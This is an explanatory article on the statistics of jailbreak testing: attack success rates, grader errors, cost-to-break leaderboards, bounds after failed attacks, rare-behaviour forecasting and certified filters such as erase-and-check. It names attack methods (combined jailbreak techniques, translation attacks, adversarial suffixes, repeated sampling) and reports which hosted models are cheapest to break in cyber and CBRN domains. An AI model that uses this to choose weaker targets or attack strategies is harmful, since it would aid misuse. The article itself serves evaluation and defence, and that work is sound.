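Chouldechova and colleagues call the term "attack success rate" misleading, because the published figure is usually a share of goals, not of attacks. A goal is one harmful thing the attacker wants, such as the ending of one novel. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, define the common version in a way that amounts to

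$$\mathrm{ASR}_k=\frac{\text{goals with at least one success in } k \text{ attempts}}{\text{all goals}}$$

A per-attempt rate helps a developer estimate how many harmful replies to expect from ordinary traffic. The rate per goal is more useful for assessing the risk from a persistent attacker, with $k$ set to the number of attempts in the claim's attack budget.

### How the rate grows with the number of tries

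The earlier figure of 63%, for at least one success in 100 attempts with a 1% chance each, comes from a general formula for $k$ independent attempts that each succeed with probability $p$:

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

When applied to a whole set of goals, the formula assumes that all of them are equally hard. If half the goals can't be reached and the other half have a 2% chance of success per attempt, the average per attempt is still 1%, but the attacker reaches only 43% of the goals in 100 attempts. If attacks always succeed on one goal in a hundred and never on the rest, the attacker reaches 1% of the goals no matter how many attempts she makes.

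A reader therefore can't convert a per-attempt rate into a rate for 100 attempts without knowing how the successes were spread over the goals. When attempts are independent, the simple formula gives the highest rate consistent with the average. In the bookshop's test, the formula gives about 17 novels at 4% per attempt and ten tries each, but the tester succeeded on only six because all her successes came from a few novels.

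Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect in an older open model, Llama 2, when they raised its temperature, a setting that controls how random replies are. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for the best of 49 replies kept rising. The added randomness gave many requests that previously had almost no chance of succeeding a small chance on each try, which made at least one success in 49 tries likely.

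They also describe a paper that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for an established one, and concluded that its own was more effective. The new attack had 392 replies per request in which to succeed, and the old one had only one. Even a 1% chance per reply gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 replies, so the comparison can't show which attack is better.

Giving attacks the same number of tries can reverse their ranking. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, an attack that rewords the request led one that wraps it in a story by 32 percentage points, but the rewording attack was allowed up to 25 replies per goal and the story attack only one. When both were allowed up to five, the rewording attack trailed by 50 points. The researchers also cut the rewording attack's separate lines of search from five to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

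A jailbreak should also succeed more often than repeating the plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 fifty times each at a very high temperature and got at least one success on 83% of them. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, though with a different grader. A test that allows many tries should therefore give the plain requests the same number of tries as a baseline.

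Repeating a request achieves much less against current hosted models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical paper behind FAR.AI's test, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) sent 360 harmful requests ten times each without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of the requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none.

### When the grader is wrong

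The choice of grader can change a result more than the choice of attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested three small open models with an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack succeeded on 96.0% of goals according to a grader that counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and on 2.7% according to a language model that judged how specific and convincing the answers were. For one of the models, the researchers read the 50 replies that a scoring program had picked as the most harmful. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English, which the phrase-matching grader counts as a success.

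No fixed correction will turn one grader's results into another's. A trained classifier, used as a third grader, counted many more successes than the language model did for the translation attack, but none for the story attack, where the language model counted 56 in 150. Nguyen and colleagues note that disagreement alone doesn't show which grader is wrong.

A grader can miss real successes or count failures as successes. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

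$$\text{measured rate}=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

TPR is the share of real successes that the grader correctly identifies, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. This FPR is different from a guardrail's false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the guardrail blocks.

Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show how two equally vulnerable systems can have different measured success rates. In their example, half the attacks on each system succeed, and the grader labels 80% of each system's replies correctly. On system A, the grader counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. On system B, it counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. Because overall accuracy is not enough, testers should measure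 both kinds of error separately for each system and each attack.

False successes matter most when a guardrail is good, because nearly every reply is then a failed attack that the grader might count as a success. They also accumulate over repeated tries. If a grader counts 2% of failed attacks as successes, and its errors are independent, a guardrail that never fails will seem to have failed at least once on 87% of goals after 100 tries at each. Someone should read every apparent success in such a test before the developer reports a rate.

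### Checking a sample by hand

Checking only the apparent successes would not reveal the ones the grader missed. Suppose a program graded the bookshop's 500 replies and flagged 20 as revealing an ending. The shop reads all 20 and finds that 16 do. It also reads 48 of the other 480, drawn at random, and finds one that reveals an ending. At that rate, about 10 of the 480 would reveal one, so the best estimate of the total is 26, not 20. The estimate is rough because it depends on a single reply, so the shop should read more of the 480.

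The shop must also weight the two groups by their size. Among the 68 replies the shop read, the program missed 1 of 17 real endings, or 6%. In the whole test, the program probably missed about 10 of 26, or 38%, because it had passed nearly all the unread replies.

Timm and colleagues checked their automated graders against 600 replies that members of FAR.AI's red team labelled by hand. The labellers first practised on ten shared examples and settled their disagreements. They then judged each reply on its substance, so a reply that opened with a refusal could still count as a success, but a harmful answer to a different question did not. Second labellers independently judged a fifth of the sample and mostly agreed with the first. Other testers could copy this procedure, although the labellers were not weapons experts and did not check whether the answers were accurate.

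The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes. The true share missed in the full test may be higher, because for the two models that often gave harmful answers, the researchers chose about equal numbers of replies that the graders had passed and replies they had flagged. If the graders flagged far fewer than half of all replies in the full test, the missed successes need the same kind of weighting as the bookshop's. Reviewers who saw neither verdict also reread the 84 replies on which graders and labellers disagreed, and they overturned 18 of the labels. Because they reread only disagreements, this step could lower the measured error but not raise it.

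### Cost to break

A success rate doesn't tell a buyer what an attack costs. If trials are independent and equally likely to succeed, the attacker needs $1/p$ of them on average, so

$$\text{expected cost}=\frac{\text{cost per trial}}{\text{success rate per trial}}$$

If each question to the bookshop's assistant costs ten cents of someone's time and 4% of questions succeed, getting an ending costs $2.50 on average. This average again hides differences between goals. For the six novels whose endings the assistant revealed, a third of the questions succeeded, so getting an ending cost 30 cents. For the other 44, the tester spent $44 worth of time and got no endings.

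FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 applies this idea to universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These techniques can form more than 100 million combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer, using harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of a domain's 72 requests.

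To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. Combinations that worked on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to the full set.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-chosen combinations | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
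|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The two lower costs are the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. For Gemini, a cost of $278 for each of 18 jailbreaks implies that FAR.AI spent about $5,000, or $5 per combination. Dividing $5 by the success rate of 1.8% also gives $278.

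Random combinations succeeded against Gemini 1.8% of the time and the expert's combinations 46% of the time, although both drew on the same 67 techniques. The 1.8% rate therefore reflects FAR.AI's way of drawing attacks as much as it reflects Gemini. At $5 per combination, the expert's choices would cost only about $11 per jailbreak, not counting the expert's pay or the extra tests that successful combinations go through. Both methods ranked the models in the same order, and the expert mostly did better in the domains where random search had already found weaknesses, which makes the ranking more believable than any single success rate.

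### Where the $14,200 comes from

With zero successes against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, dividing by the number of successes would give an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues divide by about 3 instead. If 1,000 random combinations contained three universal jailbreaks on average, there would still be a 5% chance of drawing none. So, with 95% confidence, universal jailbreaks make up at most about 3 in 1,000 combinations, and an attacker would have to test at least 333 on average to find one. At an estimated cost of about $43 per combination, that comes to $14,200.

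This is a lower limit on the average cost, so an individual attacker's cost could be lower. If 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, about a quarter of attackers would find one that works within their first 100 tries. The limit applies only to attackers who draw combinations at random from these techniques.

The $58 and $14,200 figures aren't directly comparable. The $58 reflects what FAR.AI spent with its cheap early rounds, while the $14,200 comes from a separate formula for an attacker who confirms that a jailbreak is reliable. If random search against the stronger models had cost $5 per combination, as it did for Gemini, the method behind the $58 would put their lower limit at about $1,700. The gap between the best and worst models would still be large, but FAR.AI's headline of "over a hundredfold" depends partly on that separate formula.

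Even within a single domain, the estimated cost of a jailbreak can vary widely with the method. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24. The technical paper's other formula, which also accounts for jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other, gives $206. For an attacker who skips the cheap first round, it gives $954. Timm and colleagues found that varying the formula's settings changed the dollar figures but not the models' ranking.

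The launch statement also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked "across every domain we tested". In the technical paper, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one of the five domains, and FAR.AI found no universal biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

The graders missed a third of the successful biological attacks in the hand-labelled sample, which weakens the finding that there were no universal biological jailbreaks. If they missed the same share of every jailbreak's successes, one that always worked would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses may well have been less even, since the grading did show ten universal biological jailbreaks among the expert's combinations against the older Grok 4.3. Separate evidence also suggests that developers protect biology more strictly, since they blocked over 80%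 of the plain biological requests to each of the four models before the model could answer. Still, the absence of universal biological jailbreaks is weaker evidence than the same result in cyber, where the graders missed only 11% of successes.

### What a price leaves out

FAR.AI's cost figures are for an attacker who already has its toolkit. Anyone else would have to pay to build it or be skilled enough to do without it. The launch statement therefore describes the figures as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not a market price.

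The estimates also leave out the risk of getting caught. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts, but an ordinary customer might lose their account after even a few hundred requests about nerve agents. The cost per trial should include the cost of replacing banned accounts, for example through the time penalties that Clymer and colleagues propose.

A cost estimate that leaves out skill and detection is too low for most people, but ignoring reuse makes an attack look more expensive than it is. An attacker pays once to find a universal jailbreak and can then use it on any number of requests, or give it to others, until the developer blocks it. If a hundred people share a jailbreak that cost $278 to find, the cost per person is less than $3. At the bookshop, a customer may need an afternoon to work out the renaming trick, but her friends can then get an ending with one question.

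A high cost for one method of attack doesn't rule out a cheaper method. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because running them on so many requests would be too expensive. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 combinations, but AISI got past the model's cyber guardrails in every round of its own tests.

A high cost per universal jailbreak does not mean that individual harmful answers are expensive to get. Franco (2026) ran an automated attack on Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and got 702 replies that a panel of graders confirmed as harmful. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the same model. Both results can be right because an attacker may get hundreds of answers by different means, or in less protected areas, without finding one method that works on three-quarters of the requests about a particular weapon. A developer worried about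 any single harmful reply needs something like Franco's count, while FAR.AI's measure is closer to the risk from someone who needs many answers on one dangerous subject.

### Hours of expert work

Some evaluators report an expert's time instead of money. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. The later one took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

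The expert broke the earlier system with an attack that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the later system. The increase is therefore good evidence that guardrails for biology had improved on at least one leading system. It doesn't establish an industry-wide trend, because it rests on two systems and AISI reports much less progress for some other systems and other kinds of misuse. Davies says his team took from about 30 minutes to about five hours to break the latest models from different developers.

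Timing an expert accounts for skill, which FAR.AI's dollar figures omit, but the result depends on how skilled that expert is. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Davies, who calls the measure "pretty rough", says AISI's testers have developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress. If the later team was more skilled, the fortyfold increase understates how much harder the system had become to break. Luck also affects the result, because timing stops at the first success and a second attempt might take three hours or twenty.

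AISI later needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 for cyber misuse, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. This isn't directly comparable with the previous seven-hour result, because the domain and the system were both different. AISI had earlier found requests outside biology much easier to jailbreak, so six hours for cyber may even be an improvement.

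### Computing spent

Automated attacks take few hours of human work, so researchers can measure the computing they use instead. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) object that a success rate after a fixed number of queries treats queries as if they all used the same amount of computing. One step of a gradient attack may run the model more than a hundred times to choose a few characters, while a ready-made template needs only one run.

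They therefore count every arithmetic operation that an attack uses, including those of any helper model and the grader. They plot the share of goals reached against the average computing used per goal, and read off how much it takes to reach half the goals. Against one small open model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, three attacks each succeeded on 99% of goals within ten steps, so success rates alone would have shown no difference between them. To reach half the goals, however, the gradient attack used 20.0 trillion operations per goal, an attack that rewrites its prompts used 15.5 trillion, and the templates used 8.2 trillion.

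The method also exposes weak spots that an average hides. Within a single model, some categories of harm took up to five times as much computing to reach as others. A developer who reports only the overall figure may therefore overstate how much computing an attacker needs to reach the harm they want.

Computing is still an imperfect measure of resistance. The gradient attack needed 20 times as much computing to reach half the goals against a version of Qwen2.5 with 14 times as many parameters. Most of that increase arises because each run of a larger model takes more computing, and only a small part comes from extra attack steps. An attacker who uses a hosted model also pays the developer's price per query rather than paying for computing directly. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion parameters and attacks of at most ten steps, so their figures can't be applied to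 the large hosted systems on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

### Keeping the log

A tester can't know in advance which of these measures a reader will need. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the records from earlier studies were too coarse to recalculate the rates. The bookshop could avoid this problem by keeping a spreadsheet with one row per question, listing the novel, the tester, the attempt number, the time and money spent, and the verdicts of the program and any human reader. Anyone could then calculate the rate per attempt, the rate per novel for any number of tries up to the limit, or the average cost of an ending. They could also find the six novels behind all 20 successes, which no summary figure would show.

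## What a run of failed attacks shows

Suppose the bookshop repairs its filter so that renaming the characters no longer works. It hires twenty new testers, who ask 50 questions each, and the filter blocks all 1,000 questions. The measured attack success rate is 0%, but the true rate may be higher. A filter that let through one question in 5,000 would pass this test about four times in five.

### The bound after zero successes

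The shop can calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be. If each attempt has the same chance $p$ of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them fail is $(1-p)^n$. The higher $p$ is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 1,000 attempts, this gives the 95% confidence bound of 0.30% that FAR.AI used in its cost estimate. If the true success rate were any higher, all 1,000 attempts would fail less than 5% of the time. A rate of 0.30% would still produce about 300 successes in 100,000 similar attempts.

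A clean result is much stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how often a flawed system would pass a 520-prompt test, the size of one widely used benchmark. A system that fails on one prompt in 100 would pass only 0.5% of the time. One that fails on one in 1,000 would pass 59% of the time, and one that fails on one in 10,000 would pass 95%.

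The bound also assumes that attackers choose their attempts the same way the testers did. For example, a bound calculated from FAR.AI's random combinations would not have applied to its expert, who broke Gemini 3.1 Pro far more often with the same techniques.

### When attempts resemble each other

The shop's 1,000 questions came from only twenty people. A tester who misunderstands the filter will probably fail all 50 times, while one who works out its weakness may succeed with most of her remaining questions. Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation, $\rho$. It is 0 if one tester's attempts are no more alike than attempts by different testers, and 1 if each tester either always succeeds or always fails. The usual correction divides the number of attempts by the design effect,

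$$\mathrm{DEFF}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of attempts per tester. If the shop assumes a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is $1+49\times0.2=10.8$, and the 1,000 attempts are worth about 93 independent ones. Putting 93 into the formula for the bound gives about 3.2%, more than ten times the original figure.

Kaur accepts this method only as a rough guide, because the design effect corrects the margin of error around an average, not the chance of seeing no successes. A beta-binomial model is more principled. It gives each tester a separate success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. With the same twenty testers and the same correlation, the bound is about 1.4%.

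| How the shop treats its 1,000 failures | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 independent attempts | 0.30% of attempts |
| Correlation of 0.2, beta-binomial model | about 1.4% of attempts |
| Correlation of 0.2, effective sample of 93 | about 3.2% of attempts |
| Twenty independent testers, one trial each | about 14% of testers |

The shop can't tell from its log which correlation is right, because correlation would show up as successes clustered among a few testers, and none of the attempts succeeded. It has to take a value from an earlier test in which some attempts succeeded, or publish the bound for several values and let readers choose.

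Developers rarely publish enough for a reader to make the correction. Kaur gives the example of the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, but didn't report how many were harmful. A reader can therefore estimate the share of prompts that sometimes work, but not the share of responses that are harmful.

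The last row of the table applies when testers adapt. In Kaur's view, an expert who sends a hundred messages and chooses each one based on the last reply has run one trial, because the messages are neither independent nor alike. Evaluators are most likely to misuse these formulas in their own favour by counting those messages as a hundred trials. By the stricter count, the shop has twenty trials, and about one in seven similar testers might still succeed. If the twenty testers had shared their notes throughout, the shop would arguably have only one trial, and a single failed attack gives a nearly useless bound of 95%.

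A few trials can still be good evidence if the testers are good at telling weak systems from acceptable ones. Suppose they break a weak assistant 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign then shifts the odds ninefold towards "acceptable". If they instead break the acceptable assistant 85% of the time, a failed campaign shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. These are Kaur's illustrative figures, not measurements. The shop could measure how often the testers break a weak assistant by giving them last month's version, which it knows to be weak.

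### Estimating what testers have not seen

Most tests of language models find some successful attacks, and the tester then wants to know how many working techniques the test missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species. A collector who has trapped butterflies for two years may want to know how many new species would turn up in two more.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a simple estimate while breaking German Enigma codes in the Second World War. It uses the number of species seen exactly once, $f_1$, in a sample of $n$:

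$$\hat{U}=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

$\hat{U}$ is the estimated chance that the next observation belongs to an unseen species. Suppose a tester has recorded 400 successful attacks, sorted them by technique, and found 24 techniques that appeared only once. The estimate is 24/400, so about 6% of further successes drawn the same way would use a new technique.

If we shuffle the 400 successes, the last one has a 24 in 400 chance of using one of the 24 techniques that appeared only once, which is the only way its technique could be missing from the other 399. The 401st success has almost the same chance of using a technique missing from the first 400.

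The computer scientist Marcel Böhme applied this estimate in *STADS* (2018) to fuzzing, which feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to find faults. An input belongs to a new species if it makes the software do something that earlier inputs did not. Dividing 1 by the estimate gives the expected wait for the next discovery, so at 6% the tester should expect to wait about 17 more successes for a new technique.

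The method can also help when every attack has failed. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if a fuzzer has found no error, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one. An input that exposed an error would count as a new species, so finding an error can't be more likely than finding a new species.

To use this estimate, the shop would have to sort the failed questions into kinds. If it puts all 1,000 under "blocked", no kind appears exactly once, and the estimate is zero, which is meaningless. If it sorts them by the method of asking and finds 30 methods that appeared exactly once, about 3% of further questions would use a new method. As long as the old methods keep failing, no more than about 3% of further questions should succeed.

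The answer depends on how finely the tester sorts the successful attacks. A tester who sorts 400 successes into eight broad categories will probably find no category that appears only once, while one who counts each change of wording as a separate technique may find hundreds. The shop should therefore fix its categories before the test. The estimate suits fuzzers better than people, because a fuzzer can generate inputs by the same process for weeks, while people get tired, copy each other and change their approach when something works.

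### Discovery curves and when to stop

A tester can plot the number of different techniques found against the number of attempts. This discovery curve usually rises steeply and then flattens, because later successes are more likely to repeat known techniques. Formulas from ecology can extend the curve to estimate how many new techniques another 1,000 attempts would add. The tester can stop when the estimated chance of finding something new falls below a preset limit, such as 1%.

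A run of 200 attempts that finds nothing new gives a bound of 1.5% if the tester planned exactly 200 attempts. The bound doesn't hold if she keeps testing until she gets such a run, because she will always get one eventually. Even if 2% of attempts would find something new, she would get her clean run after about 2,800 attempts on average. The same problem arises when a developer patches each break, restarts the count, and publishes only the final clean run. Readers need to know how many runs came before it.

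The shop could instead fix the number of attempts in advance, and Kaur shows how that number could depend on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the shop thinks it equally likely that the filter lets through 1% or 0.5% of attacks, and that accepting the weaker filter would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying the better one. It would then need 915 independent attacks to fail in a row before accepting the filter. If the two possible rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, it would need 9,204, and if they were 0.01% and 0.005%, it would need 92,097. Testing this way soon becomes too expensive for rare harms.

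Even a discovery curve that has been flat for weeks may mean only that the testers ran out of ideas. Nasr and colleagues' automated search usually levelled off, yet people in their contest broke scenarios it had failed to break. The curve shows what one group is likely to find next, given its habits and tools.

Comparing the techniques two teams find can help estimate how many exist. If each team finds 20 and 16 are the same, a standard ecological estimate puts the total at $20\times20/16=25$, of which the teams have found 24. If only four are the same, the estimate is 100, and they have found 36. This works only if the teams search independently. Two teams that learned from the same forum will find much the same techniques, so the estimate will be too low. The shop would do better to choose a second team with a different background and see whether the curve starts to rise again.

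### From a hundred tries to a thousand

Some researchers try to predict the results of a large test from a small one. In 2024 Hughes and colleagues found that success rates under repeated sampling, where an attacker keeps trying random variations of an attack, follow a regular curve. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain the curve by supposing that each harmful request has its own fixed chance of success per try. If those chances follow a beta distribution, the share of requests still unbroken after $N$ tries is roughly

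$$1-\mathrm{ASR}_N\approx(1-\mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $n$ is the number of tries per request in the small test and $\alpha$ is a number that the researchers estimate from its results. This is a power law, in which each tenfold increase in tries multiplies the unbroken share by the same factor. If 20% of requests are unbroken after 100 tries and $\alpha$ is 0.3, about 10% will be unbroken after 1,000 tries and 5% after 10,000.

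Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models and two graders. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate within 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method was off by an average of 12.04 points, mainly because it assumes that a request that failed 100 times will never succeed. In one case the true rate was 92.6%, and the simpler method predicted 77.2% while theirs predicted 89.4%.

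This accuracy is impressive, but the attacks eventually broke at least 72% of requests in every combination tested. The results don't show that the method would work on a well-protected system where nearly every attempt fails, and the curve can't be fitted at all without some successes. The model also implies that every request will break eventually. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) allowed for requests that never break when it applied a version of the method to another attack, but the assumed spread of success rates still fitted badly.

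### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use information that a log of successes and failures leaves out. A prompt that draws a refusal today may draw a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries. They estimate that probability, $p$, for each prompt in a small test and convert it to a score that spreads out very small probabilities:

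$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share scoring above $\psi$ falls in roughly a straight line as $\psi$ rises. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts should therefore raise the highest score by about the same amount. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to forecast the highest score in a much larger set. In principle, they can warn of harm before any prompt in the test has produced it.

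Most of their misuse experiments used prompts seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method's was too low in 72%. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision, since with a forecast of 1% the true value could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, but a raw count of zero successes would give no forecast.

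Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same answer. Measuring the probability of any harmful reply takes many samples per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. The method steers the model towards harmful replies so that they appear more often, then corrects for the steering to recover the original probability.

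A harder problem is that Jones and colleagues drew the small test and the large set from the same source, and none of their simulated attackers adapted. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on toxic prompts from real users, scoring each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 was about 60 times too low.

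Such errors can come from the shape of the curve or from a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the small test. In another of their experiments, models had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised by computer. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The top scores in the small test then came from ordinary prompts and carried little information about the optimised ones. When the researchers drew the small test only from the mildest family of prompts, the squared error more than quadrupled.

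Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts for each substance with one model following one instruction, so the prompts may have been more alike than those of real users. That could explain why the forecasting method did better in their tests. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to make their worst failures easier to forecast, which cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three. But this training needs examples of the rare kinds of prompt, and they tested it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

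### Which attacks the probability refers to

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI replays real conversations with a new model, rather than inventing prompts, to forecast how often the model will misbehave. The forecasts apply only to traffic like the sample, and people may use a more capable model differently. The simulation is also likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

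A tester can estimate very small probabilities with few attempts by working in stages. For a 1 in 1,000 outcome, the tester can take the prompts that produced the most extreme tenth of results, generate variations on them, and repeat the process twice more, because $0.1\times0.1\times0.1=0.001$. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach with as few as 200 prompts to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies.

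Eshra and colleagues first had to define a distribution of prompts, which they did by turning random numbers into text with a second model. Ordinary automated red teaming searches for prompts that cause failures without defining such a distribution, so it can show where a model fails but not how probable those failures are. But when they generated the prompts with a different second model, the probabilities changed substantially. They advise using the figures to compare models under the same conditions, not to predict how often failures will occur in real use.

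No formula here can cover a new kind of attack, because a new attack changes the distribution of prompts. Before the bookshop's customer thought to rename the characters, hardly any questions used that trick. Once she tells her friends, half the attempts might use it. Kaur puts the point mathematically: harm can be concentrated in prompts that are almost absent from a test but make up nearly all later use. A clean result gives no upper limit on later harm unless the tester can show that the two sets of prompts are alike. Splitting the test by date doesn't solve this problem.

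A developer could reply that most misuse is not inventive. Customers try about 100 times a month to get the shop's assistant to reveal an ending, nearly always by copying old tricks. If the shop draws 1,000 such attempts at random from different customers' records, and the new filter blocks them all, the 0.30% bound implies at most about four revealed endings a year, as long as customers keep asking in the same ways. The shop can check whether they do by drawing a fresh sample every few months.

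Kaur defends clean results on similar grounds. A clean run of 520 independent prompts shifts the odds towards a failure rate of 0.5% rather than 1% by a factor of nearly 14. Kaur calls this stronger evidence than a single failure, but the comparison is easy to misread. A system that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure in that run would also favour the lower rate. The calculation concerns how often a system fails on prompts like those in the test, and gives a developer no reason to dismiss a customer who has found a trick that works every time.

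## Guarantees that do not depend on a list of attacks

A claim about attacks that nobody has invented yet needs a reason why a whole class of attacks must fail. Counting failed attacks doesn't provide one. Suppose the bookshop wants its assistant to discuss a novel that comes out next month, and gives it only the first twenty chapters. No customer can then extract the ending, whether she renames the characters or uses a trick invented next year, as long as the last chapters don't reach the assistant by another route and the ending isn't easy to guess from the first twenty.

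Researchers have tried to get these guarantees for language models in two ways. They can prove that a filter catches every input of a stated kind, or they can design the system so that a deceived model cannot carry out the harmful act.

### Erase-and-check, a filter with a proof

Some jailbreaks, such as those from GCG, add a string of characters to a harmful request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence against these additions called erase-and-check. Erase-and-check runs an ordinary filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token (a word or piece of a word), then without its last two, and so on up to a limit of $d$ tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version.

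Suppose the bookshop puts a filter on customers' questions, and someone asks "How does the heroine die?" followed by fifteen tokens of gibberish that confuse it. With a limit of 20, one of the shortened versions is the original question. If the filter would have blocked that question on its own, erase-and-check blocks the longer one too, whatever the gibberish was. The theorem extends this to a whole collection of harmful prompts:

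$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{H}}\big[\text{erase-and-check}(P+\alpha)\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{H}}\big[\text{filter}(P)\big]\quad\text{for every }\alpha\text{ with }|\alpha|\le d$$

Here $P$ is a harmful prompt from the collection $\mathcal{H}$, $\alpha$ is the added string, and each procedure returns 1 if it flags the prompt and 0 otherwise. The left side is the share of attacked prompts that erase-and-check catches, and the right side is the share of plain harmful prompts that the filter catches. A tester can measure the right side without running any attacks. It was 92% when Kumar and colleagues used the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model they trained for the task. Without the erasing, twelve tokens added by GCG were enough to get every harmful prompt past DistilBERT.

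The 100% is still an ordinary test result, based on 120 prompts. By the bound for zero failures, a filter that misses up to 2.5% of such prompts could plausibly have caught all 120. The prompts also came from the same public collection as DistilBERT's training examples, so DistilBERT may be less accurate on other harmful requests.

The proof also works if the attacker can insert a block of tokens anywhere in the prompt, or scatter single tokens through it, but the procedure then has many more versions to check. For a 50-token prompt and a limit of 20, the numbers are:

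| What the attacker may do | Shortened versions to check |
|---|---|
| Add tokens at the end | 20 |
| Insert one block anywhere | about 800 |
| Scatter tokens anywhere | over 100 trillion |

Even with short prompts and at most six scattered tokens erased, erase-and-check with DistilBERT took 28 seconds per prompt on a data-centre graphics processor. Checking more versions of each prompt also increases the chance of flagging a harmless one. When erasing up to 20 tokens from the end, erase-and-check passed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. But those were easy prompts written by ChatGPT, such as a request to explain supply and demand. The false positive rate could be much higher on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

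Randomised smoothing, a popular way to certify image classifiers, takes a majority vote over altered copies of the input. Kumar and colleagues show that a voting version of their defence could cover added strings only up to half the limit, because with longer strings, most copies might still contain some of the gibberish. Their own procedure avoids this restriction because it needs only one clean copy.

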